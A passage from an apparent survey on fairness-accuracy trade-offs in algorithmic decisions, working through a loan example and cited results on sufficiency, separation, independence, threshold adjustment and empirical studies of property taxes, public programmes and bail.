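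When it passes, the loss of accuracy can be very small. In their simulations, the best unconstrained rule had a gap in success rates of up to 11.3 points, and removing the gap entirely reduced accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Their algorithm, which first estimates the probabilities and then adjusts the thresholds, also did well on photographs of celebrities. For the label "attractive", it cut the gap between men and women from 16.9 to 7.5 points and accuracy from 82.6% to 82.5%. For "big lips", it cut the gap from 11.5 to 2.3 points, but accuracy fell further, from 71.7% to 70.6%. These are partial reductions, so they don't show how much accuracy would be lost at full parity on those data.

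Zeng and colleagues see the small losses in their simulations as consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that unconstrained learning favours sufficiency. I think the number of people near the threshold explains the losses better. The loan example has perfectly calibrated scores, yet removing a gap of 7.1 points lowers accuracy by 1.25 points, because nobody scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Refusing someone at 0.6 loses 0.2 correct decisions on average. With smoothly distributed scores, the first people to be refused would be just above 0.5, where refusal is almost as likely to be correct as approval.

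### Equalising the refused as well

Sufficiency of the decision requires more than equal success rates. The people refused must also have the same repayment rate in every group. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, find the most accurate rule of this kind for scores with finitely many values. Write p for the common repayment rate among the accepted and q for the common rate among the refused. If a group has base rate π and the lender accepts a share μ of it, then

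π = μp + (1 − μ)q, so μ = (π − q) / (p − q).

Each group can attain only some pairs of p and q. A threshold, with a lottery at one score if necessary, gives the highest p and the lowest q for any given μ. Mixing the threshold rule with random acceptance gives every weaker pair. The method finds the pairs that all groups can attain and searches the edge of that region for the most accurate one.

In the loan example, the best pair is p = 73.5% and q = 26.5%. The lender accepts 777 Blue applicants and 223 Green ones. It now lends to 77 Blue applicants who score 0.4 and refuses 77 Green applicants who score 0.6, so accuracy falls to 73.46%.

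The equation also shows why the acceptance rates move apart. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

difference in acceptance rates = difference in base rates / (p − q).

Since p − q is less than 1 for any imperfect decision, under sufficiency the acceptance rates must differ by more than the base rates do. Here, a 26-point gap in repayment rates becomes a 55-point gap in acceptance rates. The less informative the decision, the larger the acceptance gap.

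Benger and Ligett applied the method to three datasets:

| Data | Groups | Accuracy without constraint | Accuracy with sufficient decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit scores | White, Black | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| COMPAS grades | White, Black | 66.3% | 65.6% |
| Income over $50,000, California | Men, women | 81.9% | 81.7% |

On the credit data, the success rate among accepted Black applicants had to rise from 79% to 91%, which means accepting fewer of them. On the COMPAS data, p − q was only 0.31. At that value, with reoffending rates of 51% and 39%, as in Chouldechova's data, the shares of Black and white defendants labelled likely to reoffend would differ by roughly 40 points. Only the income result came from training a model and testing it on new people. It left gaps of less than half a point, and its unconstrained baseline used scores without the extra calibration step, so the comparison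 may slightly understate the loss of accuracy.

For white people in the credit and COMPAS data, no threshold could produce the required pair, so the rule had to ignore some of the differences between their scores. Baumann and colleagues had already proved that the best sufficient decisions are generally unfair within all but one of the groups, because someone is refused while another member with a lower score is accepted. They mention an exception, where plain thresholds give every group the same pair. The loan example is such a case, and its best rule would still use plain thresholds if the numbers changed slightly, so the exception may not be especially rare. With more groups, it is harder to find a pair that all of them can attain, and there may be none.

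### How calibration and predictive parity became confused

Baumann and colleagues trace the confusion to statements that seem to contradict each other. Liu and colleagues and the textbook by Barocas and colleagues connect unconstrained learning with sufficiency, which is true of scores. Chouldechova's warning about calibrated scores concerns decisions. Garg and colleagues point out that sufficiency and predictive parity coincide when the score has only two values and predictive parity covers the people refused as well as those selected. A threshold creates a new two-valued prediction, which has to satisfy sufficiency separately.

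Researchers still use "predictive parity" in different ways. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) applies the term to scores, as Tang and colleagues do. Zeng and colleagues use it for the success rate among only those selected, while Benger and Ligett also include those refused.

### When keeping the whole score helps

A defender of Tang and colleagues can reply that the threshold causes the problem, and that a decision-maker who keeps the full score loses nothing. This is right if the action can vary with the score. Suppose the lender refuses applicants who score 0.1 or 0.4, charges a high interest rate at 0.6, and charges a low one at 0.9. If the interest rate doesn't affect repayment, 60% of borrowers at the high rate and 90% at the low rate repay, in both groups. The groups' overall repayment rates are still 77.1% and 70.0%, but only because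 the groups have different proportions of borrowers at each interest rate. A doctor can similarly use a risk score to choose how often to screen a patient.

*An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023) also recommends calibrated scores for ranking candidates and supporting human decision-makers, because the scores are comparable across groups. This helps the person reading the scores, but a yes-or-no decision still requires a threshold. A judge who detains everyone above a certain risk will get the same unequal success rates as software that does so. An employer who ranks 2,000 candidates and hires the top 1,000 also uses a threshold.

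Another option is to decide only the clear cases. Benger and Ligett cite earlier work by Ran Canetti and colleagues that achieves sufficiency by letting the algorithm abstain. In the loan example, the lender could accept everyone at 0.9, refuse everyone at 0.1 and send the rest to a loan officer. The automatic decisions would satisfy sufficiency exactly and be correct 90% of the time, but they would cover only half of each group. The loan officer would face the original problem with the other half, unless he or she had new information about them.

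Regulators may still judge a lender by its overall success rates, since these are easy to observe. As Garg and colleagues note, a lender learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the people it refused would have. Comparing outcomes for borrowers with the same score would better test whether a score predicts the same chance of repayment in each group, at least above the threshold. A rule that requires equal overall success rates would penalise the lender in the example for using its calibrated score in the most accurate way.

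## Must criteria that conflict with sufficiency cost accuracy?

Tang and colleagues' second claim is that every criterion incompatible with sufficiency must reduce accuracy. If accuracy is measured by the loss of a score, the claim has a short proof.

Suppose the lender knows the whole population, can use group membership as well as every feature, and measures accuracy with a strictly proper loss such as squared loss. The true probability of repaying is then the only score with the lowest expected loss, and it satisfies sufficiency. Any score that meets a criterion incompatible with sufficiency must therefore differ from the true probability for part of the population, so its expected loss is strictly higher.

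The argument applies to any criterion that the true probability violates, including some that are compatible with sufficiency. For example, a regulator might require the same squared loss in both groups when one group is harder to predict. The lender could comply by giving the easier group coarser scores that are still calibrated. These scores would satisfy sufficiency but raise that group's loss.

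The proof assumes that the lender minimises loss over the true population instead of a training sample, and that the recorded outcome is the one that matters. Biased data can undermine both assumptions. The proof also assumes that the lender can use all the information, including group membership. In the earlier example of two groups with identical features but different repayment rates, a group-blind lender does best by scoring everyone 0.5. That score satisfies independence and separation exactly but violates sufficiency. Requiring independence or separation therefore doesn't increase the loss compared with ordinary group-blind training, although a model that used group membership would have a lower loss.

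The last premise is that accuracy is measured by the loss of the scores, not by the number of wrong decisions. Without this premise, "necessarily" is wrong, as an example below shows.

### How much loss the criteria require

The proof shows that the loss must rise but not by how much. For squared loss, a score's excess risk is its mean squared distance from the true probability, so the smallest increase a criterion allows is this distance for the nearest score that meets it. In the loan example, the nearest score that satisfies independence gives each applicant the average of the Blue and Green scores at their rank within their own group, with ties broken at random. The median applicant in either group gets 0.5, halfway between Blue's 0.6 and Green's 0.4. This score adds 0.0235 to the squared loss of 0.165, about a third of the increase from ignoring the records and using only base rates.

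Liu and colleagues prove a general lower bound for separation. Their separation gap compares average scores. It is the typical difference between the average score of people with a given outcome in one group and the average score of everyone with that outcome. In the loan example, people who repay have an average score of 0.67 and people who default have an average of 0.33. If Blue applicants had those same averages, the average score of the whole Blue group would be

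0.63 × 0.67 + 0.37 × 0.33 = 0.544.

But a calibrated score must average 0.63 for Blue, so Blue people have to score 0.086 higher than others with the same outcome. For Green, the same calculation gives 0.456, but a calibrated score must average 0.37, so Green people have to score 0.086 lower than others with the same outcome. The separation gap must therefore be at least 0.086.

In general, the bound is

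separation gap ≥ noise share × spread of base rates − 2 √(excess risk / κ).

The noise share is the part of the variance in outcomes that the true probability can't explain, here 0.165 / 0.25 = 0.66. The spread is the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall rate, here 0.13. The bound is their product, 0.086. The true-probability score's gap equals this bound because Blue applicants score above average both among people who repay and among people who default, while Green applicants score below average in both.

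A score with no separation gap must therefore have an excess risk of at least (0.086 / 2)², or 0.0018. The actual minimum in the example is about 0.008, well above this bound. The bound also applies only to average scores. Full separation requires the whole distribution of scores to match, which can raise the excess risk further.

Liu and colleagues' bound for independence has no noise share:

independence gap ≥ spread of base rates − 2 √(excess risk / κ).

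Better features lower the noise share and so allow a smaller separation gap, which can reach zero if prediction is perfect. They don't lower the bound on the independence gap.

### The cheapest fair decisions

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a similar result for decisions. Within a group, the error rate is at least the difference between the acceptance rate and the base rate, because accepting more or fewer people than will repay guarantees some mistakes. If both groups have the same acceptance rate r, their error rates add up to at least

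|0.63 − r| + |0.37 − r| ≥ 0.26.

So at least one group has an error rate of 13% or more. The sum weights the groups equally regardless of size, and Zhao and Gordon point out that overall error can still be small if the group with most of the mistakes is a small minority.

This bound rules out perfect prediction under independence, but it doesn't tell us whether independence lowers accuracy in the loan example. Each group there has an error rate of 25% without any constraint, so the error rates sum to 0.50 and already satisfy the bound. To find how much independence lowers accuracy, we have to compare the best decisions with and without it.

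The table gives the most accurate decisions under each criterion. The lender can set a different threshold for each group and hold a lottery among people exactly at the threshold.

| Criterion | Blue accepted | Green accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 75.0% |
| Green acceptance rate at least 80% of Blue's | 700 | 560 | 72.4% |
| Equal opportunity | 700 | 568 | 72.3% |
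| Separation | 558 | 442 | 72.2% |
| Independence | 500 | 500 | 71.0% |

Under independence, any common number from 400 to 600 gives the same accuracy. All of these criteria lower accuracy by more than the 1.25 points lost under equal success rates.

Under equal opportunity, the lender keeps the same Blue decisions and gives loans to 268 more Green applicants, all with a score of 0.4. About 107 of them repay and 161 default, so the lender makes 54 fewer correct decisions. Separation also requires equal false positive rates, so the lender can't satisfy it just by approving more Green applicants. Instead, the lender holds a separate lottery in each group, giving loans to 158 of the 300 Blue applicants with a score of 0.6 and 142 of the 300 Green applicants with a score of 0.4. In both groups, 72% of the people who would repay and 28% of those who would default then get loans.

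Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give the thresholds behind such rules. For independence, the threshold for a group that makes up a share π of the population is

0.5 ± λ / (2π),

with a plus sign for the group that has the higher acceptance rate. For equal opportunity it is

1 / (2 ∓ λ / m),

where m is the share of the population that belongs to the group and has the outcome, and the minus sign applies to the group with the higher true positive rate.

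The number λ is the accuracy lost for each point of the gap between groups that is closed. In the loan example, independence requires λ = 0.1, which puts the thresholds at 0.6 and 0.4. Closing the 40-point gap in acceptance rates therefore lowers accuracy by 0.1 × 40 = 4 points, as the table shows. Equal opportunity requires λ = 0.0925, and closing its 29-point gap lowers accuracy by 2.7 points.

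Since these formulas use only probabilities and group membership, Sharma and colleagues can estimate the whole fairness-accuracy frontier without using the features or training a new model. They try different values of λ and record the resulting error and gap. On synthetic data, images and the Adult data, their estimated errors were lower than those of all the fairness methods they compared except one that computes a different lower bound, which need not be attainable. Many of the algorithms also fell well short of the best possible accuracy even when they were hardly constrained, so experiments with them can overstate how much accuracy must be lost to fairness. On the Adult data, though, the probabilities came from a logistic regression, so the estimated frontier is only as good as that model.

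### When the cost is zero

In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) show what determines the cost of such a rule. They define a fairness frontier as the lowest possible increase in expected cost at each required level of fairness. The frontier stays at zero up to the level that the best unconstrained decisions already reach. Beyond that, the cost depends on whose decisions have to change. With a threshold of 0.5, and leaving lotteries aside,

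accuracy lost = 2 × average of |p − 0.5| × changed,

where p is the true probability and "changed" is 1 for people whose decision changes and 0 for everyone else. A lottery counts as changing the decision for some of the people who enter it. In the loan example, all the people affected are 0.1 from the threshold, so each changed decision costs 0.2 correct decisions on average. Independence changes 400 decisions, separation 285 and equal opportunity 268.

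People exactly at the threshold cost nothing to change. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) states the classical result that the best decision rules accept everyone above the threshold, refuse everyone below it, and may treat those exactly at it in any way. This freedom is enough to make the claim of necessity false for decisions. Consider a different population of applicants:

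| True probability of repaying | Blue people | Green people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 100 |

The base rates are 62% and 38%, so independence and separation both conflict with sufficiency here. The lender should accept everyone at 0.9 and refuse everyone at 0.1. Whatever it does with the people at 0.5, it will be right for half of them, and its accuracy will be 70%.

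The lender can therefore accept 100 of the Blue people at 0.5 and 400 of the Green ones. Both groups then have a 50% acceptance rate, so independence holds with no loss of accuracy. If the lender instead accepts 148 of the Blue people and 352 of the Green ones, both groups have a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%. That satisfies separation, also with no loss of accuracy. Neither rule satisfies sufficiency of the decision. Under the second, 79% of accepted Blue people repay, compared with 59% of accepted Green people.

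Exact ties like this are unusual, but near-ties have almost the same effect. If the people in the middle row had a 51% chance of repaying, the most accurate rule would accept all of them, which means 900 Blue and 600 Green people. Refusing 300 of the Blue ones would satisfy independence and lower accuracy by only 0.3 points.

When scores are smoothly distributed, narrowing a gap in acceptance rates can reduce accuracy much less than closing it completely. Suppose that moving a group's threshold by one percentage point changes the decision for 1% of its members. Closing a 40-point gap by moving each threshold 20 points would reduce accuracy by 4 points, the same as in the loan example. Closing half the gap would reduce it by only 1 point, compared with 2 in the loan example, because the first people affected are close to the threshold. Menon and Williamson prove that the frontier is convex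 for the kinds of fairness measure used here, so each further step reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

### The cost without group thresholds

So far the lender has treated applicants with the same record differently depending on their group. If the law or the lender's own policy forbids this, the cost can be far higher. Menon and Williamson derive the best rule for this case too. For independence with equally large groups, the lender should accept a person if

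p − 0.5 > λ (q − 0.5),

where q is the probability that someone with that record is Blue. People whose records look typical of the group with more acceptances therefore face a higher threshold.

In the loan example, q is 20% for people with a score of 0.1, 40% at 0.4, 60% at 0.6 and 80% at 0.9. Equal acceptance rates require λ = 4/3. The best rule then accepts everyone at 0.4, refuses everyone at 0.6, and accepts a third of the people at 0.9. It gives loans to 333 people from each group, but only 51.7% of its decisions are correct, compared with 50% if it refused everyone. The best rule under equal opportunity is 64.4% accurate, but it also refuses some people at 0.9 while accepting everyone at 0.4.

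The reason is that good records and Blue membership go together so closely that the lender can't use one without revealing the other. Menon and Williamson call this the alignment between the outcome and the sensitive feature. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) calls the increase in error the "price of fairness" and also relates it to this alignment. If the records predicted repayment but not group, the best unconstrained decisions would already satisfy independence.

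Whether independence lowers accuracy by 4 points or 23 therefore depends on whether the lender may use group membership, not only on the population. Equal acceptance rates also guarantee little, since a lender that cannot use group membership achieves them here by rejecting most of its best applicants.

### Frontiers measured in bits

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) measures a prediction's utility by how many bits of information it gives about the outcome, rather than by correct decisions. It measures violations of separation by the separation gap, also in bits.

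Xu proves that if a developer can choose between predictors at random and record which one they used, the frontier is concave. Mixing two predictors can get as close as desired to any point on it. Concavity means that each further reduction of the same size in the violation loses at least as much information as the one before. In a test on bank marketing data, predictors could get close to separation with little loss of information, but the frontier fell steeply as the violation approached zero.

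The paper also finds no strict trade-off that holds for every population, since perfect prediction can satisfy separation. It proves that a strict trade-off exists when the features are independent of group among people with the same outcome and each group includes people with each outcome. Any score based only on the features then satisfies separation, and no score that satisfies separation can provide more information than the best of these. Any further information must come from using group membership, which violates separation.

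The loan example doesn't meet the first condition, because Blue people who repay have better records than Green people who repay. Xu acknowledges that raw data may not meet it and suggests transforming the features so that they do. The theorem therefore applies most clearly to cases where most of the conflict is already gone.

A constraint can also reduce utility measured in bits without reducing accuracy. In the population with ties at 0.5, accepting only the people at 0.9 supplies 0.172 bits of information about repayment, while the decision that satisfies separation supplies 0.119 bits. Both are correct 70% of the time. A lender that only needs to approve or refuse loans loses nothing by choosing the second, but someone who later wants to estimate default rates from the decisions has less information to work with.

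### Is some conflict unavoidable?

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) claims more broadly that any decision rule must be "either bad or unfair" whenever some mistakes are unavoidable. It measures fairness by the ratio between two groups' average losses, such as their error rates. The loan example is a counterexample to the claim as worded. The most accurate rule there has an error rate of 25% in both groups, so the ratio is already exactly 1 and fairness by this measure requires no loss of accuracy.

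The theorem matters when one group is harder to predict. If the best rule is wrong about 10% of Blue people and 30% of Green people, and the groups are equally large, requiring equal error rates raises the overall error from 20% to at least 30%. Since the lender can't do better for Green, it has to make more mistakes about Blue. Few people would want that, which suggests that equal error rates are a poor goal when the difference in error rates comes from the task itself.

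Than also studies learning from finite data when a perfect rule exists. For every learning method, there is some population where the expected cost ratio is at least 1/4, with a minimum value set for the denominator. Equal costs give a ratio of 1, which also satisfies this bound, so the bound alone doesn't show that a learner must treat the groups unequally. The paper argues more convincingly that a model class that can't represent one group's pattern will predict that group badly however much data it has.

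Another approach is to accept small violations of both sufficiency and separation. Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Impossibility*, prove what this requires for yes-or-no predictions. If both violations are small, at least one of three things must be true:

- The predictions are nearly always right in both groups.
- They are nearly always wrong, so that reversing them would make them nearly always right.
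- The groups have nearly equal odds of the outcome.

Gultchin and colleagues wanted a result stated directly in terms of accuracy. They argue that the quantity in Kleinberg and colleagues' approximate theorem is hard to interpret, because it can be close to its value for a perfect predictor even when the predictions are poor. With numbers filled in, one of their examples has a classifier that is right about only 2 of 103 people, yet the quantity is 0.985 out of 1.

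Their theorem gives orders of magnitude without constants, so a developer can't use it to work out how small the two violations could be on a particular dataset. COMPAS is far from all three conditions, with an accuracy of about 66% and reoffending rates of 51% and 39%. But the theorem suggests that collecting better features can reduce the conflict, which no choice of threshold can remove.

### Are error-rate criteria nearly free?

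Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue that independence tends to reduce accuracy, while criteria that match error rates often reduce it little or not at all. They cite work by Hardt and colleagues that equalised error rates with a negligible loss of accuracy, and work by Rodolfa and colleagues on public policy problems that reduced differences in true positive rates with almost no loss of precision. If this is generally right, Tang and colleagues' claim matters much less in practice, because separation and equal opportunity are among the criteria that conflict with sufficiency.

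The theory partly supports Dai and Xiao. The table shows how much accuracy the lender loses under each criterion, depending on how much it knows about applicants, for populations with the base rates in the loan example. The lender can use a different threshold for each group.

| What the lender knows | Best accuracy | Lost under independence | Lost under separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership only | 63% | 13 points | 13 points |
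| The records in the loan example | 75% | 4 points | 2.8 points |
| Who will repay | 100% | 13 points | 0 |

In these three cases, separation reduces accuracy less as the lender learns more, while independence reduces it least in the middle row. When the lender knows only group membership, both criteria stop it from using its only useful information. When the lender has perfect foresight, separation doesn't reduce accuracy, but independence forces the lender to make decisions it knows are wrong.

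Error-rate criteria can be met with almost no loss of accuracy when predictions are very good or many people are close to the threshold, but the criteria don't guarantee either condition. At the loan example's level of accuracy, the loss from separation is more than two-thirds of the loss from independence, so a developer shouldn't assume that it will be small.

Dai and Xiao also cite a study by Li and colleagues in which a fairness constraint based on causal paths improved accuracy. No constraint can improve on the best model for a fully known population, so the unconstrained model must have fallen short of the best one, for example by fitting chance patterns in limited data, and the constraint must have happened to move it closer.

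Unlike the criteria above, causal criteria distinguish between the ways group membership can affect a prediction. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this can reduce the trade-off. A developer models which variables influence which, decides which paths from group membership to the outcome are unfair, and blocks only those. For instance, a medical score could still reflect disease risk that really depends on sex, but not direct discrimination.

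In the loan example, group membership doesn't help the lender predict repayment once it has the applicant's record, so a criterion that forbids only a direct effect of group doesn't reduce accuracy. If the lender also considers it unfair for group membership to affect decisions through the records, the loss of accuracy can approach the loss under independence. The size of the loss depends on which causal paths from group membership to the decision are judged acceptable, and data alone usually can't establish what those paths are.

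If the blocked path carries real predictive information, the earlier proof still applies, and blocking it must increase loss on the existing population. Binkyte and colleagues respond partly by proposing a different measure, "interventional accuracy", a model's performance after specified changes to the process that produces the data. A model that ignores a path can become less accurate on today's applicants but improve on this measure if the changes would remove that path.

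## How much accuracy do fairness constraints cost in practice?

In theory, the accuracy lost to fairness is the gap between a fair model and the best possible one. Measurements on real data usually start instead from an existing model, which can often be made both fairer and more accurate. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, found a lot of room for both improvements in American property taxes.

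### Property taxes

American counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated market value. Smith and colleagues compared these estimates with the prices in 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 2,844 of 3,007 counties. They call assessments unfair if they are regressive, meaning owners of cheaper homes pay tax on a larger share of their home's value. By one measure, assessments were regressive in 98% of counties.

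Corruption and legal caps on assessments cause some of this, but the main cause is that assessors have little data. Suppose two homes are the same size, but one sells for $200,000 and the other for $400,000. If an assessor knows only their size and estimates $300,000 for both, the cheaper home is overvalued by 50% and the other is undervalued by 25%. The study's main experiments measure regressivity with the price-related differential, the average ratio of assessment to price divided by the ratio of total assessments to total prices. In this example it is 1.125, and anything above 1.03 counts as regressive. If the assessor also knew the condition of the two homes, both the errors and the regressivity would probably shrink.

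Smith and colleagues tested this by adding information to models of sale prices, without a fairness constraint. The first experiment used LASSO, a linear regression that drops weak inputs, and increased the number of property features from three up to all those available in each county. The second gave random forests the county's existing assessments, then added neighbourhood census data such as income and education.

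| Information added | Counties tested | Both accuracy and fairness changed significantly | Both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| More features of the property | 2,059 | 908 | 907 |
| Census data on the neighbourhood | 1,619 | 238 | 229 |

Accuracy here means the average percentage error on the most recent year of sales. Only ten results across the two experiments were trade-offs, though in most counties the extra data didn't significantly change both measures.

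The two improved together largely because this kind of fairness is close to being a measure of accuracy. Another measure in the study is the slope of a line relating the assessment ratio to the sale price, with both in logarithms. A slope of −0.2 means that a home with a 10% higher price has a ratio about 2% lower. If a model is calibrated, so that homes with the same predicted log price have that log price on average, then

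slope = −(share of the variance in log prices that the model leaves unexplained).

A calibrated model that explains 80% of the variance has a slope of −0.2, and one that explains 90% has a slope of −0.1. Real models aren't perfectly calibrated, so trade-offs remain possible. If two models have the same average error in log prices, the one with lower squared error can be more regressive only if its estimates are less spread out.

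Appeals can also make property assessments more accurate but less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of homes in the top fifth by price appealed four times as often as owners in the bottom fifth. A successful appeal corrects the assessment of an overvalued expensive home but leaves overvalued cheap homes as they were.

Unlike better data, a rule that banned regressivity would make the estimates less accurate. For the model that explains 80% of the variance, stretching every estimate away from the average by a factor of 1.25 brings the slope to zero with the smallest possible increase in squared error, from 20% to 25% of the variance. The property tax results are good evidence that collecting more data can improve fairness and accuracy together, but they don't measure how much a constraint reduces accuracy.

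### Four public programmes

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) imposed a fairness constraint. They studied four programmes that can each help only a limited number of people. They worked with government partners on three and used public data from a crowdfunding site for the fourth.

| Outcome predicted | Cases selected | Groups compared |
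|---|---|---|
| Return to jail, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people | White and non-white |
| Serious housing violation, San Jose | 500 properties | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| Dropping out of school, El Salvador | 10,000 students | Over-age for their grade and others |
| Classroom project not funded | 1,000 projects | Higher- and lower-poverty schools |

The measure of accuracy was precision, the share of selected cases that have the outcome. The fairness measure was the ratio of the groups' true positive rates, since a person who needs help should have the same chance of getting it in either group. Ordinary models produced unequal rates in every programme. In the jail data, the rate was 50% higher for white people. The largest disparity, in the school data, was about 250%.

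Rodolfa and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group to remove the disparity, while keeping the total number selected the same. They chose thresholds on earlier data and tested them on later data, as a real programme would have to. The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities, and precision always stayed within one percentage point of the unadjusted models' precision.

Precision is more sensitive here than the share of correct decisions. The El Salvador programme selects 10,000 of about 300,000 students. Losing one percentage point of precision would mean replacing 100 future dropouts on the list with 100 students who will stay in school. Those 200 extra mistakes would lower the share of correct decisions by only 0.07 percentage points, so a study that reported only that share could easily have missed the loss.

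### Bail decisions

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues found a clearer tradeoff. They used data on 3,377 defendants from Broward County, the source of the COMPAS dispute, to train a logistic regression that did not use race as an input to predict violent reoffending within two years. They then compared rules that each detain 30% of defendants.

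The rule that prevents the most violent crime uses one threshold for everyone. It detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The table shows the results of using different thresholds to satisfy a fairness criterion.

| Criterion | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Detainees whom the single threshold would release |
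|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

These estimates come from records and are averaged over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets, and nobody tested the rules in a court.

### Why the two results differ

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that limited capacity may explain why they found only small losses of accuracy. When a programme can select only a few people, the threshold is high, and there are many people with the outcome just above and just below it. A small change in each group's threshold may then equalise the true positive rates. They expect larger losses where capacity is less limited.

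The loan example shows that a tight limit can help but doesn't always. Suppose the lender has money for a fixed number of loans and wants to equalise the true positive rates:

| Loans available | Repaid, choosing the highest scores | Repaid, with equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 90% |
| 500 | 90% | 83.5% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 72.2% |

With 200 loans, the lender can give 126 to Blue applicants and 74 to Green ones, all with a score of 0.9, so there is no loss. With 500, it runs out of Green applicants at 0.9 and has to replace some Blue applicants at 0.9 with Green ones at 0.6. With 1,000, it replaces applicants at 0.6 with applicants at 0.4, which is a smaller gap. The cost depends on the size of this gap, and limited capacity is only one of the things that affect it.

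Capacity can't fully explain the contrast between the two studies, because Corbett-Davies and colleagues also fixed the number of people selected. In the jail data, Rodolfa and colleagues varied the length of the list, and adjusting for fairness made essentially no difference to precision at any length they tried.

Part of the contrast comes from how the studies report the cost. The single-threshold rule releases 700 of every 1,000 defendants. If 10% of those released, or 70 people, would commit a violent crime, a 9% increase is about six more crimes. Since the number detained is fixed, the fair rule also detains about six more people who would not have committed one. Precision among the detained falls by about 2 points, and the share of correct decisions falls by 1.3 points. The 9% is therefore not directly comparable with the one-point limit in the public programmes. The cost in the bail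 data still looks larger, and a few extra violent crimes may matter much more than the same number of missed housing violations.

The two studies also tested different criteria, and the loan example showed that the cost depends on the criterion.

Studies also differ in how strictly they enforce a criterion. The first steps towards equality mostly affect people near the threshold, so they tend to reduce accuracy only slightly. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, add a second reason why accuracy often drops quickly as a constraint becomes strict. They prove a bound on the extra error from using estimated probabilities in place of the true ones, and this bound is more sensitive to estimation errors when the permitted gap is small. Part of the accuracy loss measured under strict equality may therefore come from imperfect predictions,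 and better predictions could reduce it.

### Comparing methods on equal terms

Researchers have proposed hundreds of ways to make models fairer, and many papers report that a new method loses less accuracy than adjusting the thresholds of an ordinary model. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) identifies two flaws in such comparisons.

Comparisons can misstate how much a fairness constraint affects accuracy when the methods start from different models. Suppose a plain logistic regression is 72% accurate, and a new method that satisfies separation is 73% accurate. The constraint seems to have raised accuracy by one point. But the new method may use a stronger model that would be 76% accurate without the constraint, in which case the constraint lowered accuracy by three points. If the new method uses a weaker model instead, the constraint can seem to lower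 accuracy more than it does.

The other flaw is that the methods allow different amounts of unfairness. Researchers usually apply threshold adjustment until the error rates match exactly, but many other methods leave a gap. In the loan example, closing the gap in true positive rates lowers accuracy by 0.0925 points for each point closed. A method that leaves a gap of five points would score almost half a point higher on accuracy than one that closes it completely, even if the two would be equally accurate at the same gap.

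Cruz and Hardt correct for the first flaw with a step they call unprocessing. They take a model trained under a constraint and choose new thresholds for each group that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are. They correct for the second flaw with an algorithm that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap, so they can compare methods at the same level of unfairness.

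They then trained 11,000 models using 20 combinations of learning algorithms and fairness methods, including ordinary training. Five of the six datasets came from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the sixth covered medical spending. In every test, they took the model with the most accurate underlying scores and adjusted its thresholds. At every level of separation, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as all the others, within the margin of error.

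The finding fits the theory of calibration. If a score is calibrated by group, the most accurate threshold is the same for everyone, so unprocessing should leave an ordinary model almost unchanged, as Cruz and Hardt found. Models trained under the two best-performing constraints also became similar to ordinary ones after unprocessing, which suggests that these constraints had mostly changed the decision thresholds.

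Some fairness methods beat ordinary training on accuracy. On three of the five census tasks, the model with the best underlying scores came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that these methods may have done better because they used more computing power, since one took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary version. They also cite work in which fairness constraints made models more robust to errors in the training labels.

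The choice of groups can also make it look as if fairness constraints don't reduce accuracy. With four racial groups, the most accurate income model had a 38-point gap in error rates. With only the two largest groups, the gap was 16 points, and on two other tasks it was below one point before any adjustment. A method tested only on those two tasks would appear to achieve fairness without losing accuracy, because there was almost no gap to correct.

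Threshold adjustment isn't always the best method. Xian and Zhao point to artificial examples in which training under a constraint does better because the model class is too simple to contain the true probabilities. They also cite a proof that threshold adjustment can match such training if the scores are multicalibrated with respect to the model class. Cruz and Hardt found no case where another method beat threshold adjustment, but they tested only tabular data, not images or text.

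### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Setting thresholds by group requires using group membership, which American law forbids in lending. A lender can instead train several models and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. This can work because many different models can have nearly the same accuracy, which is called model multiplicity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes models that reach their predictions in different ways from models that make conflicting predictions about the same people. Only conflicting predictions can change the gap between groups.

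Suppose the lender's model is slightly worse than the best possible one and wrongly refuses 100 applicants whose true probability of repaying is 0.6. It loses 20 correct decisions, so its accuracy is 74% instead of 75%, whoever those applicants are. But their group matters for the gap in acceptance rates:

| Applicants wrongly refused | Accuracy | Blue accepted | Green accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
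| 100 Green | 74% | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| 100 Blue | 74% | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

A lender that built the first model could switch to the second and narrow the gap by 20 points without losing accuracy. The best possible model has a gap of 40 points, and narrowing that gap would reduce accuracy because no applicant is exactly at the threshold.

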